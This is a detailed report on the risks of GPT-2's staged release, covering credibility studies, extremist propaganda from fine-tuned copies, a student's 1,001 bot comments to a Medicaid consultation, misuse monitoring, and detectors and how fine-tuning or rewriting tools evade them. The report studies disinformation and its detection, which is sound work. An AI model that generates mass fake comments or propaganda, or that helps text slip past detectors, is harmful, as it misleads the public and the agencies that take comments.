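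The researchers added up the three answers and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10. The lowest possible total is 3 and the highest is 12, so the simplest rescaling is:

credibility = believable + accurate + clear − 2

The last column below reverses this formula to recover the average answer.

| Model | Mean credibility (1 to 10) | Average answer (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 355M | 6.07 | 2.69 |
| 774M | 6.72 | 2.91 |
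| 1.5B | 6.91 | 2.97 |

The 355M model scored significantly lower than the 774M and 1.5B models. The difference between those two was small enough to be chance, and OpenAI cited it as a reason for releasing the 1.5B model. But Kreps and McCain expected that the difference would become significant with more readers. Nineteen of the 1.5B model's 200 readers also gave top marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774M model. These top scores may matter more than the average to a propagandist who publishes only the best stories.

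The readers' comments show that stories could contain a lot of nonsense. One person had read that the United States and North Korea had fought two long nuclear wars. Another noticed that a story left the United States out of the UN Security Council. Other readers called their stories well researched, or thought the events sounded like something Donald Trump would allow. People who spotted mistakes often explained them away and rated the story credible because it seemed plausible. Several suspected fake news, but none said that a machine had written the story.

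All the stories in these surveys were based on a single news event. In the second study, the researchers tested the model sizes one after another, starting with the 355M, so news between surveys could have affected the comparison. They also published no score for a real article on the same scale, so it is hard to know how good 6.91 is. Kreps and McCain measured credibility, which is the first step of a successful disinformation campaign, but a reader who finds a story credible may still not share it or change their mind about anything.

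### Propaganda for four extremist movements

The Middlebury Institute's terrorism centre, another OpenAI partner, examined whether an extremist group could train GPT-2 to express its ideology. Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie argued that such groups often need only comments that roughly fit the topic, because many of them try to swamp the discussion under a popular video or in a Facebook group. They also thought generated text could help introduce recruits to an ideology and signal to existing members.

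Researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 for each of four movements. They trained the white supremacist copy on the manifestos of five attackers, including Anders Breivik, and the jihadist copy on translated speeches by the leader of the Islamic State. They used a book and 22 issues of a radical environmentalist magazine for the anarchist copy. They used older works for the Marxist-Leninist copy, such as Mao Zedong's *Little Red Book*, because recent texts from groups outside government were rare. They didn't state which size of GPT-2 they used.

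Each copy then produced about 50 texts that began "The greatest danger facing the world today is". To get longer passages, the researchers fed the last sentence of each output back in as a new prompt, three times. They had no good way to measure ideology directly, so they compared vocabulary. One test listed the words that were common in one copy's output and rare in the others'. In another, a program grouped the texts by topic without data on which copy had produced them. The texts separated fairly cleanly by movement, though one version of this test produced no obvious right-wing topic.

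OpenAI summarised this as evidence that extremist groups could use GPT-2 to generate synthetic propaganda. The printed samples vary in quality. The Marxist one is dense but recognisable. The anarchist one reads like a magazine article about income inequality and even claims that left-wing governments tend to make it worse. The jihadist one has the right vocabulary but soon stops making sense. One white supremacist text first calls for the destruction of Christianity, then attacks Islam. The researchers traced this to a passage in Breivik's manifesto that sets out arguments against Christianity in order to refute them, and GPT-2 had reproduced the arguments without Breivik's rejection of them.

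No readers took part in this first study, and word lists can't show whether propaganda would persuade anyone. The centre planned to ask experts and ordinary readers to tell the fakes from real extremist writing. A later survey, *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?*, tested experts in a similar way, using fake paragraphs imitating Islamic State magazines and fake posts imitating incel forums, which cater to men who resent women for their own lack of sexual relationships. The experts gave the fakes high credibility scores and had trouble recognising them as fake.

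### A thousand comments on a Medicaid plan

The researchers never released the reviews, news stories and propaganda. But Max Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes a test on a live government process. US agencies must invite public comments on many planned rules and consider the relevant ones. Weiss, then a 21-year-old Harvard student, had learned how much advocacy groups valued these comments. He wanted agencies to understand how easily someone could fake them, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments* (2020).

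Weiss chose a proposal from Idaho to change the conditions for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. He used Woolf's free notebook to fine-tune the 124M model on 18,896 comments people had submitted about similar plans in 17 other states. The model generated 179,034 different comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them, kept the 1,001 most coherent and relevant, and submitted those between 26 and 30 October 2019.

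Weiss submitted 1,001 of the consultation's 1,810 comments, or 55.3%, as the paper states. He had marked each one with a hidden identifier, and on the first working day after the consultation closed he told the agency which ones were his. The agency withdrew them all from consideration.

The comments made legal and practical arguments, mostly against the plan. Some cited invented experiences, which an agency could have mistaken for real testimony. One was written as the view of "a physician and health educator", and no reader in Weiss's later test recognised it as machine-written.

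For that test, Weiss recruited readers on Mechanical Turk and first showed them six easy examples, three from people and three obvious failures by GPT-2. Of the 198 who finished the survey, 108 got at least five of these right, and he counted only those 108 readers' answers in the main test. Each of them judged 20 comments, drawn at random from 50 of his and 50 of the others. They were right 49.63% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 47.68% to 51.58%, so they did no better than chance. The paper's discussion gives this as a score out of 26 comments, but the results show that it covers only the 20 in the main test.

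Readers mostly assumed that a person was writing. They took 69% of the GPT-2 comments and 67% of the genuine ones to be human. Typing errors or capital letters made readers suspect some of the genuine comments. Others still contained the words "[Insert Comment Here]", probably left over from a campaign's form letter.

The readers had passed a screening test and could earn a bonus for accuracy, which makes their failure more notable. But Weiss had thrown out about half of the comments he looked at, so the test measured GPT-2 with a human editor. The editing wasn't much work, since Weiss could have sorted all 2,082 comments in about eight hours at the survey respondents' average of 13.5 seconds each.

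Fake comments were also an old problem. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications, received some 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. According to Weiss, researchers traced more than 21 million of them to programs that swapped words in a template. A sentence with eight slots and three options for each can appear in 3⁸ = 6,561 versions, but the versions share a structure, which is how the researchers found them. Such programs could already produce comments in bulk. GPT-2 made fake comments harder to detect because they had no common template, and the smallest model was enough to do this.

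### Three kinds of attacker

OpenAI also looked for real misuse. Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible attackers into three tiers by skill and resources:

1. People with little skill or money, who may have a political motive or just be curious.
2. People with moderate programming skills who could build a malicious product, such as a spam tool.
3. "Advanced persistent threats", the security industry's term for skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as state-backed hackers.

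The company monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously organised hate campaigns or spread disinformation. It also talked to security experts and to policymakers in defence and intelligence. The first two groups often plan in public, so forums are a good place to look for them.

OpenAI found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but they seemed to know little about machine learning. A few stated explicit plans. OpenAI attributed the early interest to press coverage of the announcement, and the discussion had declined by mid-May 2019. Later discussions turned to spam and phishing, which can succeed at high volume even if almost everyone ignores the messages, but nobody appeared to be writing code for this. In November, OpenAI concluded that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

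Programmers in the second group had built and shared bots that connected GPT-2 to Reddit and Discord, a chat service. Such bots could be harmless, as disumbrationist's forum showed. Solaiman and colleagues considered the potential for abuse high, because malicious groups also organise on these services. But they thought turning the bots into a working malicious product would take time, and judged the immediate risk minimal.

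They had much less to report about the third group. They knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but didn't say which ones or for what purpose. OpenAI said it couldn't devote significant resources to fighting such actors and left that work mainly to governments and specialised companies.

### GPT-2 accounts on Twitter

Apart from the sexual content that AI Dungeon 2 produced, the later record adds little.

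*TweepFake* (Fagni, Falchi and colleagues, 2020) gives the best count of GPT-2 accounts on a public platform. The researchers wanted real machine-written tweets for testing detection software, and found 23 Twitter bots that imitated 17 human accounts. Ten of them used GPT-2. These ten posted 3,711 of the roughly 12,800 machine-written tweets in the collection, and a single bot posted almost half of those 3,711. Another bot, with 128 tweets, is labelled only "OpenAI" and may also have used GPT-2. These accounts may have posted more than the collection shows, because the researchers sampled some timelines to get equal numbers of human and machine tweets.

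The collection shows that people used GPT-2 on Twitter, but not how many used it to deceive. Fagni and colleagues found the bots by searching for words such as "GPT-2" and kept only accounts whose description, web address or related code mentioned text generation. Anyone running a secret propaganda account would have left such words out. The researchers wrote in 2020 that they knew of no case of misuse involving machine-written posts on social media.

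### Why finding nothing proves little about skilled attackers

The owner of a hosted model can search its logs for signs of abuse, as OpenAI did with AI Dungeon. A copy of GPT-2 on someone's own computer sends no data to OpenAI, so OpenAI has no logs to search.

Misuse of a local copy can still come to light if the attackers talk about it, if somebody recognises the text as machine-written, or if a leak or police investigation exposes the operation. How much to conclude from finding nothing depends on how likely these are. Suppose that, if misuse were happening, monitoring would find it with probability q, and that it never raises a false alarm. Then:

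odds of misuse after finding nothing = odds before × (1 − q)

If amateurs boast on forums so often that q, the chance of a search finding their misuse if it exists, is 80%, an empty search cuts the odds of misuse to a fifth of what they were. If a state-backed group is so discreet that q is 5%, the same search cuts the odds by only a twentieth. These values of q are illustrative, but amateurs really are less discreet. OpenAI's monitoring is therefore decent evidence that amateurs weren't misusing GPT-2 on a large scale in 2019, but almost no evidence about whether professionals were. OpenAI acknowledged both points at the time.

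Another reason to doubt that professionals relied on GPT-2 is that, as Solaiman and colleagues noted, it was still difficult to get consistently convincing messages from it without a good deal of human oversight. A state that already paid people to write propaganda could have saved some of their time, but they would have had to remove implausible output. Weiss's eight hours of sorting suggest that this was a small obstacle for short comments. It would have been a bigger one for long articles, where GPT-2 had more chances to make mistakes.

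### Open models in 2025 and 2026

Extremists eventually customised a language model, as the Middlebury researchers had expected, but the known example involves a newer model than GPT-2. In 2023, users of 4chan's politics board turned Meta's LLaMA model into an antisemitic chatbot. By 2025, much of the concern had moved from text to images. According to ADF Magazine's *From deepfakes to chatbots terrorists embrace AI to spread propaganda* (2025), terrorist groups were using AI to fake scenes of injured children and of attacks that never happened. At least one group linked to al-Qaida had offered workshops on making visual propaganda with AI. The article's examples don't show whether the groups used open-weight models, which anyone can download, or hosted services.

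Evidence of misuse of open-weight models is clearer in hacking, which wasn't among the four malicious uses OpenAI named in 2019. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, describes attackers increasingly handing the work to machines. They use what the NCSC calls "agentic offensive frameworks", programs in which a language model chooses and carries out the steps of a break-in. Security professionals originally built them to test their clients' defences. The NCSC's advice to organisations, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), covers such attacks.

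The frameworks need a language model to run on. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC as saying that attackers combine them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to hosted models. The reported remarks give no breakdown between the two, so the share of attacks that depends on open weights is unknown. The distinction matters for stopping attacks because a company can close a reseller's account but can't switch off a local copy.

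The NCSC's view of the risk AI adds resembles OpenAI's 2019 concern that GPT-2 would make existing kinds of abuse cheaper. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but according to Martin, the agency stressed that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that the tools gave them no capability a typical attacker would otherwise lack.

This rise was also recent. Three weeks earlier, when the NCSC published its annual report, officials warned of an "unprecedented" number of incidents to come. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software companies were finding far more vulnerabilities with AI, but that experts hadn't yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The two statements may be compatible, since attackers can use AI to exploit old weaknesses rather than the newly found ones.

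GPT-2 couldn't have run such a framework. It continues a text and soon drifts from how the text began, while a break-in requires a model to issue commands, read the results and change its plan. METR estimated GPT-2's time horizon, the length of software task it can complete half the time, at two seconds. The NCSC's published remarks don't identify the open models involved, so their time horizons can't be compared exactly with GPT-2's. But a model that could complete ten-minute intrusion tasks half the time would have a time horizon 300 times as long as GPT-2's, and OpenAI's hosted o3 had already passed ten minutes in 2025.

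Hacking is also easier to notice than propaganda. A break-in can leave traces on the victim's computers whatever model the attacker uses, and the victim has a reason to look for them. The NCSC learned of the attacks partly because organisations in several sectors reported them. Someone who reads a fake review or a machine-written comment usually has no such traces to find and no reason to look for any.

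## Could GPT-2's text be detected?

A detector is a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a piece of text, such as a fake review. It needs only the text, so it can be used on text from any copy of GPT-2, including copies OpenAI can't monitor or switch off. In November 2019 OpenAI said it was publishing the 1.5B weights "to facilitate detection of outputs of GPT-2 models". With the weights, researchers could generate as many examples as they needed, including from fine-tuned copies. OpenAI released its own detector at the same time, though it acknowledged that people trying to avoid detection could use it too.

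### Counting words

OpenAI had published a simpler detector in May 2019. It counts the single words and pairs of neighbouring words in a text, and gives more weight to those that occur in few documents. From labelled examples it learns how strongly each one points to GPT-2 or to a person, then combines them:

P(machine) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Each x is the weighted count of one word or pair, each w is its learned weight, and b is a constant. Clark, Radford and Wu report the detector's accuracy in their notes. Half the test texts came from GPT-2 and half from WebText, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

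| Model that wrote the text | Choosing among all tokens | Choosing among the 40 likeliest |
|---|---|---|
| 124M | 88.3% | 96.8% |
| 355M | 88.9% | 95.2% |
| 774M | 77.2% | 94.4% |
| 1.5B | 74.3% | 92.7% |

Text from the larger models was harder to detect, especially when they sampled from all tokens. Restricting sampling to the 40 most likely tokens, as OpenAI suggested to users, made detection easier because GPT-2 then used too few names and too many pronouns. Accuracy was also about 15% lower on texts of 500 characters, roughly a long paragraph, than on longer texts.

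### Measuring how predictable the text is

A detector can also run the text through a language model and calculate the probability of each token, as Carlini and colleagues later did to find memorised text. A program that keeps picking likely tokens produces text with a high average probability, while people more often choose less likely ones. The detector flags any text whose average probability is above a chosen threshold, and it needs no training examples.

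Solaiman and colleagues report that using the 1.5B model's probabilities to detect GPT-2's text was 83% to 85% accurate when GPT-2's choice was restricted to 40 tokens, which is less accurate than counting words. The method also depends on how the text was generated. When GPT-2 could choose any token, its text was less probable than human writing, so a threshold set for one case would mislabel text in the other. Researchers still use the method as a baseline. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) includes a version that calculates the probabilities with one of Meta's Llama models.

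Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) turned the same idea into a visual aid, *GLTR*. Their website ranks each word by the probability that a language model, such as the 124M GPT-2, assigned it at that point. Words among the model's top 10 predictions appear in green, the rest of the top 100 in yellow, the rest of the top 1,000 in red and all others in purple. A sample from the 1.5B model was mostly green and yellow, with no purple. Words outside the top 100 were about 2.4 times as common in human texts as in generated ones.

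Thirty-five students from a university class on language processing took part in a test of GLTR. They judged five texts without GLTR's colours, received a short tutorial, then judged five more with the colours. Their accuracy rose from 54.2% to 72.3%. Three of the five texts in each round were machine-written, so calling every text fake would have scored 60%, which is above the students' accuracy without GLTR but clearly below their accuracy with it. Some of the improvement may have come from practice or the tutorial, since everyone did the rounds in the same order.

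Experience also helps people recognise machine-written text. Solaiman and colleagues describe a study in which paid online workers did about as well as chance, while university students who had first discussed several examples did much better. By 2025, many people had read a great deal of machine-written text. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025) found that these users are good at recognising it.

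### Training a language model as a detector

OpenAI's most accurate detection method was to fine-tune RoBERTa, Facebook's model for analysing text, to distinguish WebText examples from text generated by the 1.5B GPT-2. In a test on 5,000 samples of each, all 510 tokens long, the fine-tuned model was right about 95% of the time.

The detector's accuracy passed 90% only when a text reached about 70 words, which is longer than many reviews and most tweets. Detectors trained on a large model's text worked well on text from smaller models, but those trained on a small model's text worked less well on text from larger ones. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that text from future, larger models would be harder to detect.

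These results only weakly support OpenAI's argument that releasing the weights would help detection. RoBERTa needed examples of the 1.5B model's text, but OpenAI had already published a collection of them in May. In the probability test with 40 tokens, the 124M model detected the 1.5B model's text as well as the 1.5B model did, and the 124M weights had been public since February. The 1.5B weights were more useful for studying text from fine-tuned copies, which the published collection did not include.

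Fine-tuning made detection harder. Clark and colleagues tried the first two methods on text from a 1.5B model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on Amazon reviews. The detection rate of the word-counting detector fell from 92.7% to 70.2%, though about half of the drop was because the reviews were shorter. The probability test fell only from 81.8% to 76.2%, making it the better of the two. One likely reason the word-counting detector fell further is that it had learned the vocabulary of WebText, which differs from that of product reviews.

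Adelani and colleagues could still detect their fake Amazon reviews with up to 97% accuracy using a different detector, Grover, the fake-news model whose code the Brown students later adapted. The reviews came from the smallest GPT-2, which may have made them easier to detect. Fine-tuning still makes text from newer models harder to detect. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), detectors' accuracy fell by nearly 30 percentage points on social media posts from a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. People were right 61.2% of the time on posts from a model without fine-tuning and 53.9% on posts from a fine-tuned one.

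### Why 95% was too low

OpenAI's tests used equal numbers of human and machine texts. On a website where machine-written posts are rare, the same detector would mostly flag people. Suppose that 1% of a million posts are synthetic, and that the detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It catches 9,500 of the 10,000 synthetic posts, but also flags 5% of the 990,000 human ones, or 49,500. Of the 59,000 posts it flags, only 16% are synthetic. In general, with accuracy a and a synthetic share s:

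share of flags that are correct = a × s / (a × s + (1 − a) × (1 − s))

| Accuracy on each kind | Synthetic posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 99.9% | 9,990 | 990 | 91% |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 99 | 99% |

In August 2019 OpenAI said that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate on many kinds of generated text. As the table shows, even at 99.9% accuracy, about one in eleven flags is wrong. OpenAI's detector made errors on about 5% of texts, at least 50 times the error rate that range allows.

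The calculation changes if machine-written text is common. If it made up half of all text, 95% of the flags would be correct. The calculation also changes if the detector judges a group of accounts instead of a single post. The Middlebury researchers found that Grover caught only a small percentage of their fine-tuned propaganda but almost never flagged human writing, and they argued that this was enough to raise suspicion about a whole network. For example, if a detector flags 2% of synthetic posts and 0.1% of human ones, a network with 1,000 synthetic posts would get about 20 flags, while one with 1,000 human posts would get about one.

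### Looking at accounts instead of text

Websites can also look for abuse without analysing the text. Solaiman and colleagues list several signals: how long someone took to write a message, how many accounts share an internet address, and how the accounts are connected. A person can't type a 300-word comment in two seconds, however human the comment sounds. These signals don't become weaker as language models improve, and OpenAI expected more websites to need them.

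Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, relies on such evidence against covert propaganda networks. Its investigators "focus on behavior, not content", according to Meta's *Q4 2024 Adversarial threat report*. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes the same policy, under which the company removes networks for using false identities together to mislead people, whatever they post. According to Dawn, a Meta official assessing the company's own defences said in 2024 that they "appear to be effective" against campaigns using generative AI.

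Account data can expose a campaign without showing whether a machine wrote its posts. That may be enough for a website, which would want to remove a network of paid trolls anyway. A teacher with a single essay needs to know whether a machine wrote it, and usually has no comparable data. The method is also weak against someone who generates one fake review and posts it by hand from an ordinary account.

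### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's 2019 detector no longer works on most machine-written text. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 newer models rewrite abstracts of scientific papers. When the detector was set to flag 1% of human abstracts, it caught a median of 0.1% of the rewrites. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested a detector trained on GPT-2's text at a setting that flagged text more readily, and it wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of human passages, depending on the genre. The Hugging Face page for OpenAI's detector warns against using it to accuse students of cheating with ChatGPT.

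Commercial detectors do far better. Epoch AI tested three of them in June 2026 on 495 human passages, and two didn't label any of the passages as AI-written. All three caught at least 99% of the text that newer models wrote from a simple request. When the models imitated a particular author, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the text.

General-purpose models have also become good detectors. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with written instructions and no special training. It caught 97% of fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Pangram 4.1, a leading commercial detector, also caught 97% and flagged none of the human texts. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker. Among the million posts above, a detector that catches 97% and wrongly flags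 0.01% would produce about 9,800 flags, 99% of them correct.

That meets OpenAI's 2019 standard for false alarms but not for misses, and misses can jump when a new model appears. Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detectors on each company's earlier models. These caught over 99% of the rewrites by one Meta model but only 3.8% of those by its successor, Muse-Glimmer, whose vocabulary was very different. An earlier Pangram version, 3.3.2, flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts but missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. Updates can help. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) reports that Pangram classed 66% of GPT-5.4's abstracts as human shortly after the model's release, and that a later version did much better.

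False alarms are harder to measure on recent writing because researchers can rarely be sure that a person wrote it, so most tests use texts from before ChatGPT. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found few false alarms on pre-ChatGPT essays, but considerably more when it counted "mixed" labels as false alarms. Detectors also disagree. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Pangram and GPTZero gave different answers on 118 of 1,000 articles.

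Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as machine-written. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), the detector Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of abstracts that a model had lightly edited. A journal that allows such editing would consider these false alarms. The same study found that rewriting tools defeated the leading detectors, although Jabarian and Imas had found Pangram resistant to the one rewriting tool they tested.

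Institutions already act on these results. Nakajima and Mizuno report that a 2026 conference screened one group of submissions with Pangram and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review. Machine-written text can be far more common than the 1% in the example above. Pangram flagged 770 of the 1,559 recent peer reviews that Desai and colleagues collected.

None of these newer studies tested the detectors on GPT-2's own text, and detectors that work on current chatbots may not work on GPT-2. Companies train chatbots further to follow instructions, which gives their writing a recognisable style, but GPT-2 had no such training. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, found that Pangram and GPTZero often classed text from newer models without this training as human. OpenAI's 2019 detector might therefore still be a better choice for GPT-2's text, because GPT-2's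 published weights haven't changed since the detector was trained.

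## Did the staged release achieve its aims?

When OpenAI withheld the 1.5B model in February 2019, it did not say whether or when it would release it, and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. MIT Technology Review, reporting on that discussion in August, described "staged release" as a revised stance that OpenAI had taken in May. In February the company wanted to limit how many organisations could copy the model early and to give others time to prepare. In May it added the aim of studying each size before releasing the next.

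### The argument over withholding

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, described the first reactions a day after the announcement in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). He wrote that every layperson he had spoken to was amazed, but that academics who worked on language were largely negative, complaining that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to generate hype. He agreed that it was mainly a larger version of an earlier model. But he thought the academics had missed the point, because the hard part of a new technology is often proving that it can work at all. He had been warning about language models for a while, but few people took notice until OpenAI showed them results.

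Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, argued for release in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as nuclear weapons, and deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Knowing about a bomb doesn't protect anyone from it, he reasoned, so society has to restrict access, but a deception loses most of its power once people know it is possible. Stalin could fool people by erasing executed rivals from photographs because few knew that photographs could be altered. Photoshop later gave schoolchildren the same ability, and society coped because everyone had heard of Photoshop. Zhang expected society to cope with generated text too, once people knew about it.

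Zhang also doubted that GPT-2 was good enough to be dangerous. In OpenAI's showcase story, about unicorns that speak English, the animals seem to have one horn in the first sentence and four in the second. An absurd prompt like this also makes an absurd continuation harder to notice. He worried that other laboratories would copy OpenAI's secrecy and that nobody could check their results. He would accept at most a short delay, with a release date fixed in advance.

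Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in the same magazine with *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He worried mainly about astroturfing, or faking grass-roots support for a cause. The fake net neutrality comments of 2017 had stood out because they were so alike. Varied comments had required human writers, who were slow and expensive, but GPT-2 could write them cheaply. A short comment also leaves little room for the contradictions Zhang had found.

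Zelikman didn't accept the comparison with Photoshop either, arguing that people mostly use pictures to support what they say in words, so they can manage with less trust in pictures. If they can't trust the words, websites have to change. Websites could verify every user's identity, but users would lose their anonymity. Users could instead listen only to people they already trust, but that would end open forums.

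Later events counted against each writer on one point. Eight months after this exchange, Max Weiss used the 124M model to write more than half of the comments in a real government consultation, and his test readers could not tell them from genuine ones. This was the astroturfing Zelikman had described, and it used a smaller model than the one Zhang considered harmless. Weiss's readers knew that a machine had written some of the comments, but this didn't help them tell which. More suspicious readers would have rejected more of the genuine comments as well as more of the fakes.

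Zelikman predicted that Reddit "would be basically flooded" with realistic, biased posts if anyone published a complete model. OpenAI published one that November, but in 2020 the researchers who collected machine-written tweets still knew of no misuse involving such posts.

### Whom the delay kept out

Howard tried to work out who could afford to copy GPT-2. OpenAI's previous model had taken eight GPUs a month to train, and the new one had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed 80 GPUs for a month. Amazon rented out servers with eight GPUs for $7.34 an hour:

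10 servers × 720 hours × $7.34 per hour ≈ $53,000

He estimated the cost at $50,000, then doubled that to allow for trial and error. The first figure was close to the Brown students' $50,000 and Karpathy's later estimate of $43,000 for OpenAI's own run. Someone prepared to wait ten months could buy eight gaming cards and a machine to put them in for about $20,000.

A government trying to swing a foreign election could easily pay this, and Howard thought a foreign power was the most likely to misuse the model. Small organisations couldn't, including some that might have built defences. He compared an immediate release to a zero-day attack, in which hackers exploit a security flaw before anyone can fix it. A delay would avoid that but leave fewer people able to study the model and counter its misuse. He reached no conclusion on whether OpenAI should release it. Zelikman supported the delay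 but conceded that those with the most to gain from GPT-2 could often build their own.

Howard expected at least a couple of months to pass before another organisation replicated the model. Leahy made a copy in June, but it was poor and he kept it to himself. The public could not download a 1.5B model until late August, six months after the February announcement, when the Brown students released OpenGPT-2. By then, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, but they had not published a full-size model. OpenAI therefore partly met its February aim of limiting early copies, mostly because other laboratories chose to cooperate. From late August until November, it continued to withhold its 1.5B model although the public could already download one about as good.

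OpenAI's own conclusions were modest. In the final report, Solaiman and colleagues accepted that "security through obscurity", or protection that depends on secrecy, was no longer valid in this case. They thought the delay had mainly affected people with low or moderate skills. When OpenAI released the last model, it acknowledged that "motivated actors can replicate language models without model release".

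### How community tools weakened the stages

For people with low or moderate skills, the delay depended on how much work each new release required, which was very little after the first one. The four sizes share one design, with the same list of tokens and the same 1,024-token context. They differ in a few settings, such as the number of layers (12, 24, 36 or 48). A program that reads these settings from a file can load any of the four if the computer has enough memory. Text already converted to tokens for the small model could be reused unchanged for a larger one.

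The setup command in RubbaBoy's fork of Shepperd's code accepts every model size from 117M to 1558M, and users switch sizes by changing one word. Hugging Face had the 774M weights ready a day after OpenAI released them, and the 1.5B weights ready on the day of their release. According to its release notes, Woolf's gpt-2-simple could run the 774M model by 28 August, eight days after OpenAI released it.

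Fine-tuning took longer. Woolf blocked users from trying it on the 774M model until there was a way to do it "without being super-painful". He removed the block on 28 December because some people had managed to fine-tune both larger models by then.

OpenAI released the 1.5B model 77 days after the 774M model, having said that malicious use of the smaller model could change its plans for the larger one. Throughout those 77 days, the easiest tool for beginners did not let users retrain the 774M model. OpenAI therefore had to decide on the final release before most amateurs could adapt the 774M model. AI Dungeon 2, the first hugely popular use of the 1.5B model, appeared a month after that release. Players soon sent Walton disturbing examples of its stories, but these came too late to affect the staged release.

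The small models were also capable of some of the misuse OpenAI feared. The table lists the four malicious uses OpenAI named in February and, for each, the smallest GPT-2 model that could do any part of it in the published tests.

| Feared use | Smallest size that managed part of it | Public since |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading news | 355M, when a person picked the best stories | May 2019 |
| Faked or abusive posts | 124M, for product reviews and comments to an agency | February 2019 |
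| Impersonating people online | No test by OpenAI | – |
| Spam and phishing | Discussion on forums, but no working example | – |

Anyone could generate fake reviews or comments with the small model OpenAI released on the first day. Withholding the larger models could at most have kept those fakes from getting longer and more coherent.

### What people did with the nine months

The delay gave researchers time to study the model. OpenAI's partners ran surveys and propaganda experiments on it, and OpenAI tested several ways to detect its text. But it is hard to find a decision that the results changed. In August, in the same post that released the 774M model, OpenAI wrote that the Cornell survey and a similar study of Grover made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". In November, the small gap in credibility between the two largest sizes made OpenAI more inclined to release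 the last one, and it did so even though the Middlebury team had used GPT-2 to generate extremist propaganda. OpenAI's posts listed the factors it was weighing but never said what result would have stopped a release, so an outsider can't tell whether the research changed the schedule.

The staged release gave people time to prepare, which led to much discussion. The Partnership on AI, a group of companies and non-profits, held a dinner with OpenAI to discuss when to publish risky research. In June, the two began a joint project on the subject, and OpenAI testified to the US Congress about synthetic media. Researchers at Cambridge and the Thoughtful Technology Project then published a working paper on release practices.

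Practical defences were less advanced. In November OpenAI's detector was still well short of the accuracy the company thought real use would require. Weiss's fake comments arrived a week before the final release, and the agency learned about them only from Weiss. The public had not become especially alert to machine-written text either. No reader in the second Cornell study mentioned it as a possibility.

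### Did it teach AI developers to be careful?

Zelikman had another argument for withholding GPT-2, which didn't depend on how dangerous the model was. He wanted researchers to practise on a case with limited consequences, so that they would have expectations and guidelines when a harder one came. He would have supported a fixed delay if he had believed lawmakers and researchers would deal with the problem within a set time. Leahy gave a similar reason for keeping his copy private, and OpenAI finished the last stage of its release partly to provide a complete example.

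Some developers, including Hugging Face and the team behind Grover, followed that example in 2019. That August, the AI newsletter The Batch suggested in *How to Share Dangerous AI* (2019) that staged release might be what "white hats need to stay one step ahead of malefactors".

OpenAI did not repeat the staged release with its next model, GPT-3. In comments to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) explained that it had offered GPT-3 only through its own servers because this brought in money for research and allowed it to respond to misuse. It also thought it safer to widen access gradually than to publish a model it could not take back. The choice was cautious but also profitable, and a company with no safety concerns might have made it too, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI had learned caution from releasing GPT-2.

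### Jack Clark's second thoughts

Jack Clark co-wrote OpenAI's announcement and later moved to Anthropic. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Clark (2024) judged that every misuse OpenAI had listed did eventually happen, but mostly with much better models, much later and with less serious effects than he had expected. He thought the most disruptive use so far was filling the web with low-grade text to make money, which OpenAI hadn't listed.

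Clark said part of the mistake was that he and his colleagues had asked what "an evil OpenAI" would do with GPT-2, when very few organisations had OpenAI's skills. Large-scale misuse came only with products as simple as ChatGPT. Ease of use can't be the whole explanation, because by September 2019 a beginner could retrain GPT-2 in a browser with Woolf's notebook, and widespread abuse did not follow. ChatGPT was simpler still, but it also produced far better text.

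He also regretted how little evidence OpenAI had offered. For example, it had warned that people would use GPT-2 to impersonate others but had not run an experiment to test this. The comparison of real and generated news stories was more useful because it gave people a result to argue about.

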